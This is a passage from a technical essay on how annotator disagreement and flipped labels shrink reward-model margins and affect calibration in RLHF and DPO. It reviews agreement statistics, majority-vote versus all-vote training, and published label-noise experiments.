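| Summarization labelers | 72% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Summarization researchers | 73% | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| InstructGPT training labelers | 72.6% | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| InstructGPT second group | 77.3% | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 0.92 | 2.50 |

Some published agreement rates don't belong in this table because they don't compare two individual annotators. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four judgments per pair and reports a leave-one-out rate, which compares each annotator with the rest of the group. This rate averages 67.0% and ranges from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. If "the rest" means the majority of the other three, 67% corresponds to only about 62% agreement between two individuals, because a majority judgment is less noisy than one person's.

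The HREF annotators had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly before they could take part. This suggests that most of their disagreement comes from harder comparisons, although someone who gets one easy pair in five wrong on average would still pass about 38% of the time.

Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, HH-RLHF, has one choice per pair, so its labels alone don't give an agreement rate. When Shen and colleagues artificially flipped some labels, reward models trained on HH-RLHF became unsure of their predictions sooner than models trained on some other datasets. They suggest that its labels were already noisier. They also found that its paired answers are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset. Similar answers would produce small margins even without annotator errors, so I'd treat this indirect evidence of extra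 label noise as weak.

### From agreement to margins

If each annotator independently chooses answer A with probability p, two annotators agree when both choose A or both choose B:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

If two annotators agree 73% of the time, each picks the more common choice with probability p = 0.84, and the margin is log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.65. Agreement is lower than p because either annotator can depart from the common view. Using 73% as p would give a margin of only 0.99.

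The calculation fails when p varies across pairs, because an average agreement rate determines only the average of (p − ½)². Suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is again 73%. The margin is infinite on the first group and zero on the second, so no pair has the calculated margin of 1.65.

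A more realistic population lies between these extremes. If margins follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2.4, annotators also agree about 73% of the time. Half the pairs have margins within 1.6 of zero, and about one in ten has a margin more than 4 from zero.

These populations also imply different limits on reward-model accuracy. A model that always picks the more popular answer would match 84% of labels in the first population, 73% in the second and about 80% in the third, so the agreement rate isn't in general a ceiling on accuracy. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set 72.4% of the time. That is close to the limit if the labels are a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin tosses, as in the second population, but well below the limits for the other two.

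Combining votes helps distinguish the populations because a majority vote is more reliable than a single vote only where a real majority exists. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If researchers choose each answer with the same probability as labelers do, agreement would rise to 78% if all pairs were equally disputed and to about 76% if margins were normally distributed, but it would stay at 72% if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous choices and coin tosses. The result comes only from pairs with enough shared labels, but it makes the coin-toss mixture unlikely for this dataset.

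Even if we knew the full distribution of choice probabilities, we could not determine how much label noise shrinks reward margins, because annotators' mistakes and real differences in taste can produce the same split of votes. We would need an external standard to tell them apart.

Agreement does limit the possible rate of independent label flips. If every label flips independently at rate ε, two annotators can agree at most (1 − ε)² + ε² of the time, even if they would otherwise always choose the same answer. Agreement of 73% therefore rules out a uniform flip rate above about 16%. The rate of 0.2 in the running example would limit agreement to 68%, so it is higher than the summarization and InstructGPT figures allow.

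That bound fails if annotators make the same mistakes. When two annotators both believe a confidently stated falsehood, their shared error moves the margin in the wrong direction without lowering the agreement rate.

One labeler's errors can also be correlated. InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons, so one misplaced answer could reverse several labels. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the data. They solved this by keeping the comparisons from each ranking in the same batch.

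### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously merged the votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. They either called a tie or chose the better answer and said whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored both answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues used the difference between each annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference.

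A pair counted as disputed if annotators favored different answers, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

These shares are hard to compare because they depend on the number of annotators per pair and because the datasets asked different questions. If every annotator had an 84% chance of choosing the same answer, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs with three annotators, 50% with four and 58% with five. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. This also points to more disagreement in MultiPref.

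To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers developed a list of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then used it to code 50 new pairs from each. They concluded that differences in taste or in how people read an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. One pair could have several causes, and the main ones, excluding refusals, are listed below.

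| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt has more than one valid reading. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line.

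The coding is good evidence that annotators often had a reason to disagree, but weaker evidence about how many labels were mistakes. The researchers inferred causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. They also coded only disputed pairs, so the results don't show whether answers in undisputed pairs differ in length or format just as often. The error category covers faults in the answers, which one annotator might notice and another miss. Wrong clicks can't be detected from the text. In the three-day retest described earlier, ten people repeated only 68% of their choices, which stable differences in taste can't explain.

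The distinction between taste and error matters because a noise-corrected loss suits slips but exaggerates the majority's preference when people simply want different things.

### Majority labels and all labels

Engineers with several votes per pair can train on the majority's choice or treat each vote as a separate example. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models both ways, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On about 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they measured the probability each reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher. This probability is never below 0.5, so it measures the size of the margin, not whether the model picked the right answer.

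| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Disputed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Disputed, significant preferences both ways | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

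Training on every vote lowered the average probability in every row. Converted to log-odds, the average for all pairs fell from 1.16 to 0.61 on MultiPref and from 0.97 to 0.79 on HelpSteer2. The log-odds of an average probability differ from the average margin, but they indicate the size of the change. If the whole reward scale fell by the MultiPref ratio, the effective KL coefficient would nearly double.

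The change is in the direction the theory predicts. When three of four annotators choose A, training on every vote gives a target reward margin of log 3, or about 1.10, if the model fits that pair independently of the others. Majority voting reduces the same split to a single label for A, as a unanimous vote would.

The size of the change is also plausible for MultiPref. For close pairs, taking the majority of three independent votes increases the margin by a factor of about 1.5. With four votes, the factor is about 2.4 if engineers discard even splits. Training on all votes instead of majority labels should therefore multiply margins by between 0.42 and 0.67, and the MultiPref ratio was 0.52. The HelpSteer2 ratio of 0.82 is a smaller change than this predicts. One possible reason is that more of its disputes were split nearly 50/50, and majority voting doesn't make those labels more decisive.

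When labels are decided by majority vote, the fitted reward margin depends on how many people voted. In the running example, with a true margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the fitted margin is 0.99 with one vote per pair, 1.51 with three, 1.92 with five and 2.29 with seven. Majority voting can partly undo the shrinkage caused by independent labeling mistakes, but with enough votes the fitted margin exceeds the true one. Majority voting also increases the margin when annotators disagree because their tastes differ, even though there is no error to correct.

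Reward models trained on majority labels had only slightly higher ranking accuracy than those trained on all votes. Measured against every annotator's label, the MultiPref models were right 66.3% of the time with majority labels and 64.8% with all votes. For the HelpSteer2 models, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%.

Comparing these accuracies with the average probabilities gives a rough check on calibration, since a calibrated model's average confidence should match its accuracy. On MultiPref, the model trained on all votes had an average confidence of 64.7% and an accuracy of 64.8%. With majority labels, average confidence was 76.2% and accuracy was 66.3%. On HelpSteer2, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 1 percentage point with all votes and 4 with majority labels.

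The averages include pairs that most annotators called ties, but the accuracy figures may not. On MultiPref, removing these pairs raises average confidence to 67% with all votes and 80% with majority labels. The smaller margins with all votes still predict an individual annotator's choice much better.

### Why disputed pairs kept large margins

Disagreement lowered reward margins overall, but not specifically on the disputed pairs. When the model was trained on all votes, the average probability on MultiPref was 0.663 for disputed pairs and 0.669 for agreed ones. Pairs with significant preferences in both directions had the highest average, 0.690, although the theory predicts smaller margins where people are more divided.

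HelpSteer2 came somewhat closer to the prediction, but the difference was still small. The average fell from 0.718 on agreed pairs to 0.678 on disputed ones, equivalent to margins of about 0.93 and 0.74.

Majority voting explains the pattern only for the models trained on majority labels, because it removes the dissenting votes from their training data. The other models were trained on all votes, so something else must have kept the disputed pairs from standing out.

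Whether a pair shows disagreement depends partly on chance. If each annotator had a 0.84 probability of choosing the more popular answer in every pair, about half the pairs with four votes would include a dissenter. Nothing in the text would show which half, so a reward model couldn't predict it from held-out answers, and shouldn't. A unanimous vote among four people is also weak evidence that everyone else would agree.

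Chance can't fully explain the disagreement, because other models trained on the same data could partly predict which pairs people would dispute. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a mean reward and a variance, which plays a role similar to the spread of tastes in the theory. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

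When the researchers treated a small margin as the sign of a dispute, Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, slightly worse than chance. The better dispute detectors ranked answers about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did.

A likely reason is how a single reward score generalizes across prompts. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whether it is longer by 100 words or 300, and most training pairs differ by 100. A reward that rises linearly with length then has a margin of 0.41 for a 100-word difference and 1.22 for a 300-word difference. The model would predict that 77% of people prefer the longer answer when the difference is 300 words, although only 60% do.

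In this example, the margin reflects both how much two answers differ and how much people agree about them. That would explain why the models gave smaller margins to agreed ties than to disputed pairs. Tied answers are often similar, whereas people can easily disagree about whether a very long answer is better than a very short one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

The average probability of 0.67 looks too low for pairs without any dissent, but 0.66 isn't obviously too high for pairs on which three of four people might agree. Pooling seems to have spread the effect of disagreement over the whole dataset, so that disputed pairs reduced the margins of clear ones. A single lower KL coefficient could restore the overall scale, but it would enlarge the margins of disputed pairs just as much.

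Replacing human annotators with an AI judge may hide their disagreements entirely. Zhang and colleagues gave the pairs to a language model with a standard judging prompt. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 57.3% of the disputed pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones, so it did treat some disputed pairs as closer. If a judge picks the same response each time, its labels for a disputed pair look like a unanimous human vote, and the fitted margin will probably be larger than human choices justify.

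### Disagreement among slight preferences

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of HelpSteer2 answers directly. Annotators marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The researchers scored these labels as 1, 2 or 3, and used a plus or minus sign to show which answer the annotator preferred. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

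For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar votes and averaged them. They discarded the 10% of pairs whose three votes differed by more than two points and a further 22% whose average rounded to zero.

Under the scoring rule, votes for the same side can differ by at most two points, so each of the 10% must have had votes on both sides, with at least one stronger than "slightly better". When votes span no more than two points, their average can be near zero only if people voted "slightly better" for opposite answers. About two thirds of the disagreements over which answer was better therefore involved only slight preferences. Keeping the three closest votes inflates this share somewhat because it removes strong dissenting votes.

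Annotators also often disagreed on close comparisons. Among the pairs that passed the range limit and averaged a slight preference or zero, 40% had votes in both directions.

The order of the answers may also have influenced the labels. Annotators favored the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer by 18.5% to 14.8%. Stronger preferences were split almost evenly, at 23.1% to 21.7%.

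Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favor the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. A general difference in quality should tilt strong preferences toward the second answer at least as much as slight ones. The tilt is concentrated among slight preferences, so a reading-order bias fits better. No experiment has separated the two explanations by swapping the answers.

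Difficulty had a similar effect in the summarization data. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from one policy, and about 80% when they compared a sample from a weaker model with a human-written summary. If pairs within each group were equally disputed, these rates would imply margins of 1.2 and 2.1. After the researchers discussed cases, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion may have corrected oversights, but it also meant their judgments were no longer independent.

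This evidence is a reason not to treat the overall disagreement rate as a uniform flip rate. If flips happen mainly near ties, a correction that assumes the same rate everywhere would overestimate large margins. The evidence doesn't show that annotators make more errors on close pairs than the Bradley-Terry model already allows. When the true margin is 0.4, the model predicts that 40% of people will choose the lower-reward answer, and a reward model learns from those choices that the margin is small.

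Filtering out disagreement can also make annotators look more reliable than they are. The processing steps in HelpSteer2-Preference raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but the annotators were no more consistent than before. In every remaining pair, all the retained votes favored the same response. A reward model trained on these labels learns from pairs on which the retained votes agreed, so its probabilities may not match how a new annotator would vote on a typical pair.

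Preference strength can be useful without such a strict filter. Wang and colleagues multiplied the standard loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength, so slight preferences counted least. This raised the score on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy, from 91.5 to 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness raised it further, to 93.7. If every vote on a pair has the same strength, the weight cancels and the margin that minimizes the pair's loss stays the same, but the weighting still changes which pairs most influence the shared reward.

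They also tried subtracting the strength from the margin inside the logistic function, so that stronger preferences require larger margins. This does change the scale. In the running example, if every vote were "slightly better", the fitted margin would rise from 0.99 to 1.63 with the same split of votes. On RewardBench, this loss scored 91.5 without the helpfulness training, the same as the standard loss, and 93.0 with that training.

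Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but leaving them out made the model worse. Excluding the labelers with the lowest agreement rates didn't help either. Noisy labels on close pairs still carry information about which answer is better and how small the difference is.

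## Reward models trained on flipped labels

Researchers can flip labels in a preference dataset at a known rate and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on the original labels. In most of these experiments they measure only ranking accuracy, which falls slowly as the flip rate rises. In the few where they also measure probabilities or margins, those change much more.

### Accuracy with 30% of labels flipped

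Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair with a fixed probability. They used four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and SafeRLHF, which covers safety as well as helpfulness. On each dataset, they trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows held-out accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of peak accuracy.

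| Dataset | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models tolerate flipped labels until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. Scores on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench also held up until about 40% of the labels were flipped. On its harder chat and reasoning questions, most of the models performed too poorly to show any effect of the flips.

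Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% on this measure. Keeping 95% of the peak would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, which preserves most of the lead over guessing, but keeping 79% would mean 55%, which loses about three quarters of it. The measure also favors weak models. A model that peaks at 60% can't fall below 83% of its peak without doing worse than chance. This may partly explain why the smallest base model appears more robust than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all four datasets.

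### How the ranking survives

Flipping labels at a rate below one half preserves the majority preference, so a reward model trained on enough comparisons still learns it. Suppose annotators prefer the answer with a worked example in 70% of 1,000 comparisons. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers that share to 58%. The margin for a worked example falls from 0.85 to 0.32, but 58% is still about five standard errors above one half, so the model will almost certainly still score answers with worked examples higher.

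Flipped labels are more likely to mislead the model about features that matter in only a few comparisons. If only ten comparisons differ in some feature, and the same 70% preference applies, the majority of labels will favor the wrong side about 10% of the time before the flips and 31% of the time after them (splitting ties evenly). Accuracy should therefore fall first where answers differ in subtle or unusual ways. This fits the table, where three of the four base models lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF, whose paired answers are unusually alike. The exception is the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on part of HH-RLHF.

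### Confidence and calibration

At a flip rate of 30%, the formula for a single pair limits the predicted probability to 70% and the fitted margin to 0.85. A clean probability of 75% should fall to 60%. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the probability that a reward model gave to the better answer did move toward 50% as the flip rate rose, for every dataset and model size. With enough flips, models trained on different datasets became indistinguishable.

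This confirms the direction of the predicted change but not its size, because the paper plots the distributions of the probabilities and doesn't report average margins. A few probabilities above 70% wouldn't contradict the theory, because the ceiling applies to pairs that annotators compare directly, and the plots use RewardBench pairs that the model had never seen.

Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error. They entered each test pair twice, once in each order, and grouped the predictions by probability. Within each group, they compared the average predicted probability with how often the first answer was better. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For a Llama 2 chat reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flipped.

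Flipping labels reduced the calibration error, which could only happen if the original model was overconfident, with probabilities that were on the whole too far from one half. If a well-calibrated model had an average confidence of 80%, flipping 30% of its training labels would lower its confidence to 62%. If its ranking stayed the same, its calibration error would rise from zero to 0.18. Part of the original model's overconfidence may come from differences between the training and test data. The training labels in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, which may choose more consistently than people do, and the test set, RewardBench, contains different kinds of prompts.

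Flips can lower a model's calibration error even if they leave its margins too small, because the error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 77%, which gives an error of 0.18. With 30% flips, the formula lowers its confidence to 68%. If accuracy stays at 77%, the error falls to 0.09, but the model is now underconfident. These figures are invented, but the two errors nearly match the published ones. Shen and colleagues also point out that a useless model can achieve perfect calibration by giving every answer a 50% chance.

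### Average margins at different flip rates

More recently, Wu (2026) measured margins directly in *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu swapped the labels on 0% to 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models for one pass over the data. The base models were DeBERTa, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion. Wu then computed the average margin between the labeled winner and loser on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

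According to curves fitted to the results, the average margin halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's ranking accuracy changed far less: it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and remained above 61% with 30% swapped.

Under the formula for uniform flips, a small margin halves at a flip rate of 25%, and a large one halves at a lower rate. DeBERTa's figure of 16.3% is the rate at which a margin of 2.7 would halve, and a margin of 2.7 means 94% confidence. That seems too high for a typical pair in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. A minority of large margins may dominate the average, or the model trained on the original labels may have been overconfident, like the UltraFeedback model.

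Gemma's margins shrank more slowly than the formula predicts. Gemma's halfway point is less certain, because Wu trained only three Gemma models at each swap rate and tested no rate between 30% and 50%. The optimizer could also have hidden some of the shrinkage, as AdamW partly hid the weak gradients in the DPO runs described earlier. Either way, the result is a reason not to use the formula to predict how much a particular model's margins will shrink.

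Wu also found that high-confidence correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs with the original labels to almost none with half the labels swapped, while high-confidence wrong predictions did not increase. This matches the theory's prediction for a model that learns the average of many labels. A model that memorized individual flips and generalized from them would make more high-confidence mistakes.

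A reward model's rankings of individual pairs can change much more than its accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 11.3% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, judged by the test labels. With 30% swapped, it reversed 20.4%. Some rankings would probably differ between any two training runs, even without swapped labels, so the swaps don't account for all of these reversals.

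Swapping labels also made the rewards depend more on answer length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. When Wu swapped half the labels, which leaves no information about preferences, the rewards were close to zero but still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Reward normalization would therefore be a poor remedy for very noisy labels, because it would restore the spread of the rewards but more of that spread would reflect length.

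### Reward gaps before any flips

The original labels already conflict enough to affect the margins. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten Llama 2 reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For each training pair, they averaged the ten margins between the recorded winner and loser.

About a quarter of the averages were negative, although the models had trained on those labels. In these cases, evidence from similar pairs had outweighed the pair's own label, so the models hadn't memorized the whole dataset. If people preferred the same kind of answer 75% of the time, a quarter of the labels would contradict the majority even if nobody had made a mistake, so the share of negative averages isn't an estimate of the flip rate.

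The paper gives three examples that show how widely the margins varied:

| Prompt | Average margin | Standard deviation across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test efficiently | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Planning an outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A request for a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Interpreted as log-odds, the last margin means that only about one annotator in 9,500 would prefer the answer that supplies an address, and the first means that about one in 350 would make the recorded choice. Human labels are rarely that reliable. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to relabel validation pairs, it agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest margins, a log-odds of only 3.1. Agreement was 54.4% for pairs with margins near zero and 16.4% for the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but the comparison suggests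 that the margins rank the pairs well and overstate certainty at the extremes.

Large margins also varied more across the ten models than small ones did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble scoring strong preferences and serious labeling errors consistently. Differences in overall scale would produce the same pattern. If the ten models had the same relative margins but their scales varied by about 11%, the standard deviation would be 1.0 for a margin of 9.16 and almost zero for a tie. Measuring shrinkage therefore requires several training runs at each flip rate, because the scale can change between runs on the same labels.

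### Losses for suspect labels

Wang and colleagues used the ten-model margins to decide which labels to distrust. They divided the training set into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful training data.

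Reversing these labels improves the ranking if the models are right about them, but it also removes evidence that people disagree. In the running example, about 27% of the recorded labels favor answer B. If engineers reverse all of them, every label favors A, and the fitted margin grows without limit unless the same weights must also fit other pairs. This affects scale much as majority voting does, except that the majority comes from reward models trained on the same labels.

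Another of their losses adds an adaptive margin, which requires the reward model to separate two answers by more when the ten models consider the preference stronger. For a label that favors A, the loss replaces the model's margin z with z − μ, where μ is the ten models' average margin for A over B. A label that favors B gives the same expression with the sign reversed. The loss is therefore lowest at

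z = μ + logit(q),

where q is the share of labels that favor A. (The formula in the paper puts μ outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so this derivation assumes a misprint.) If the ten models have already learned the log-odds in the labels, μ equals logit(q) and the new margin is twice as large. In the running example it would rise from 0.99 to 1.98, almost exactly the true margin of 2. That is a coincidence, because the loss would double the margin at any flip rate, including zero.

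Label smoothing helped most on the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell toward zero while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Smoothing kept the training loss away from zero and raised accuracy. This agrees with the theory, in which smoothing limits the margin for a memorized label. The adaptive margin alone helped only slightly on these pairs, but combining it with smoothing worked particularly well.

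When training on the full dataset, Wang and colleagues smoothed only the labels that the ten models disputed and added the adaptive margin everywhere. These two changes affect the scale in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues compared the losses by accuracy, which doesn't show which effect was larger. They also warn against comparing raw scores from different reward models because their ranges differ. Even within one training run, the rewards of both chosen and rejected answers rose over time while the difference between them hardly changed, so a rising average reward isn't evidence of a larger margin.

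### Annotators who err on close pairs

People make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, which uniform flips don't capture. Sun and colleagues built this pattern into their simulated annotators. They scored every answer with an existing reward model and treated the scores as the true rewards. The annotator then picked the better of two answers with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true reward gap and β, in this formula only, measures the annotator's skill. This is the noise-temperature model with T = 1/β. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%.

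In one experiment, small reward models were trained on numerical representations of text from 40,000 simulated comparisons, then used to pick the best of 500 answers to new prompts. The experiment compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a classifier that looks at each answer separately, predicts whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the reward. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than the classifier's as errors became more common.

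Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their ranking, which a uniform noise temperature preserves, so margin shrinkage can't explain the worse results. They most likely come from having too few labels to overcome the extra randomness. The experiment helps separate the effect of too few labels from shrinkage, but its results may not carry over to policy training with a KL penalty. Engineers who switched to the classifier would have to choose the KL coefficient again, because the difference between two of its scores isn't a Bradley-Terry margin.

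The simulated annotators make fewer mistakes when the answers differ more in quality, so Sun and colleagues also varied the gap in quality within pairs. When they built every pair from two middle-ranked answers to the same prompt, the reward models often failed to improve the selected answers. Pairing answers to different prompts helped substantially, because the reward gaps were larger. This benefit mostly disappeared when the pairs already combined the best and worst of ten answers. It isn't clear that pairing across prompts would work with people, because the simulated annotator's preferences come from a single scale of scores, while a person may have no good way to decide whether a poem is better than an unrelated piece of code.

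In a further experiment by Wu, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly eliminated the average margin for both base models, while swapping the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact. In theory, the high-margin swaps should do more damage. Reversing every label on a pair with a true margin of 4 changes the better response's share of the labels from 98% to 2%, compared with a change from 55% to 45% for a margin of 0.2. The result also conflicts with the experiments of Yu, in which errors near ties barely mattered, and with those of Wang and colleagues, who improved accuracy by reversing low-margin labels. Until someone replicates the result and explains the difference, it is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are more harmful.

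In other simulations, the chance of a flip depends on the examples being compared. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger, and flips these second-order labels more often when the strengths are similar. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels according to answer length, which creates a bias toward shorter answers. Such flips can shrink a correct preference or teach the model a wrong one, which more data would then reinforce.

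With graded labels, annotators may also err by judging every preference as too strong or too weak. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with systematically shifted labels. Average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Fully random labels reduced it to 53.2%. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margins, which could have grown or shrunk under shifted labels without changing the order of the answers.

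### Noise in the original labels

All the experiments on human data start from labels that already contain mistakes and disagreement. In Wu's study, fifty online participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. When the experimenter presented an answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, they noticed in only 9% of cases. Asking annotators to justify their choices may therefore catch few recording errors.

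If 10% of a dataset's labels are already flipped, flipping 30% of its labels at random raises the total flip rate to 34%, since some of the new flips correct old ones. The added flips can appear to do less damage than they would to clean labels. For a true margin of 4, the existing noise lowers the fitted margin to 2.05, and the added flips lower it further to 0.64, a fall of 69% from 2.05. The same flips on clean labels would lower it from 4 to 0.81, a fall of 80%.

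Errors in the test labels hide part of the damage as well. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

With 20% of the test labels wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. If its true accuracy falls to 80%, its score falls to 68%, so a ten-point drop looks like six. The model appears to keep 92% of its peak accuracy when it has kept 89%. The average margin between labeled winners and losers is less vulnerable to this distortion. Independent test errors at rate e multiply the margin by 1 − 2e at every training flip rate, so they don't change the flip rate at which it appears to halve.

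Noisy test labels can make the wrong training method look best. Wang and colleagues evaluated their reward models on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The standard loss and the adaptive margin alone scored best on the original labels, but their accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. The methods that reversed or smoothed suspect labels were more stable on all three sets and did better overall. Choosing a reward model using only the original validation set would therefore have meant picking one that had partly learned to reproduce the errors in that set's labels.

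## Policies trained on flipped labels

Flipped labels shrink reward margins much faster than they damage rankings. In theory, a policy trained on such labels at a fixed β should stay too close to the reference model, label smoothing should keep it even closer, and a noise-corrected loss should let it move further away. Experiments that compare finished policies can test this prediction, but they are weaker evidence of resistance to noise, because a loss that moves the policy further can score better whether or not it reduces the effect of wrong labels.

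Early results suggested that noise greatly reduced policy performance. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added noise to preferences for summarization and dialogue. They reported that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower a policy's win rate by 30 points.

### Movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped

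Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. A GPT-2 model received the first 20 tokens of an IMDb movie review and had to complete the review positively. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, which gave six pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4 and trained each policy for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the 10,000 training pairs. DPO, cDPO and rDPO all used a β of 0.1.

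Before the flips, the higher-scoring review always won, so the clean labels imply no finite margin. After the flips, it won 60% of the time, which implies a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The table compares the margins that minimize each loss with the average rewards in the experiment. It assumes that cDPO and rDPO used the true flip rate. SLiC is a related method with a hinge loss, which stops raising a label's margin once that margin reaches 1.

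| Loss | Minimizing margin | Reward, step 200 | Reward, step 400 | Reward, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO, clean labels | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At step 1,000 the rewards follow the predicted order, except that cDPO and IPO, whose predicted margins are nearly equal, are reversed, with a difference of 0.01.

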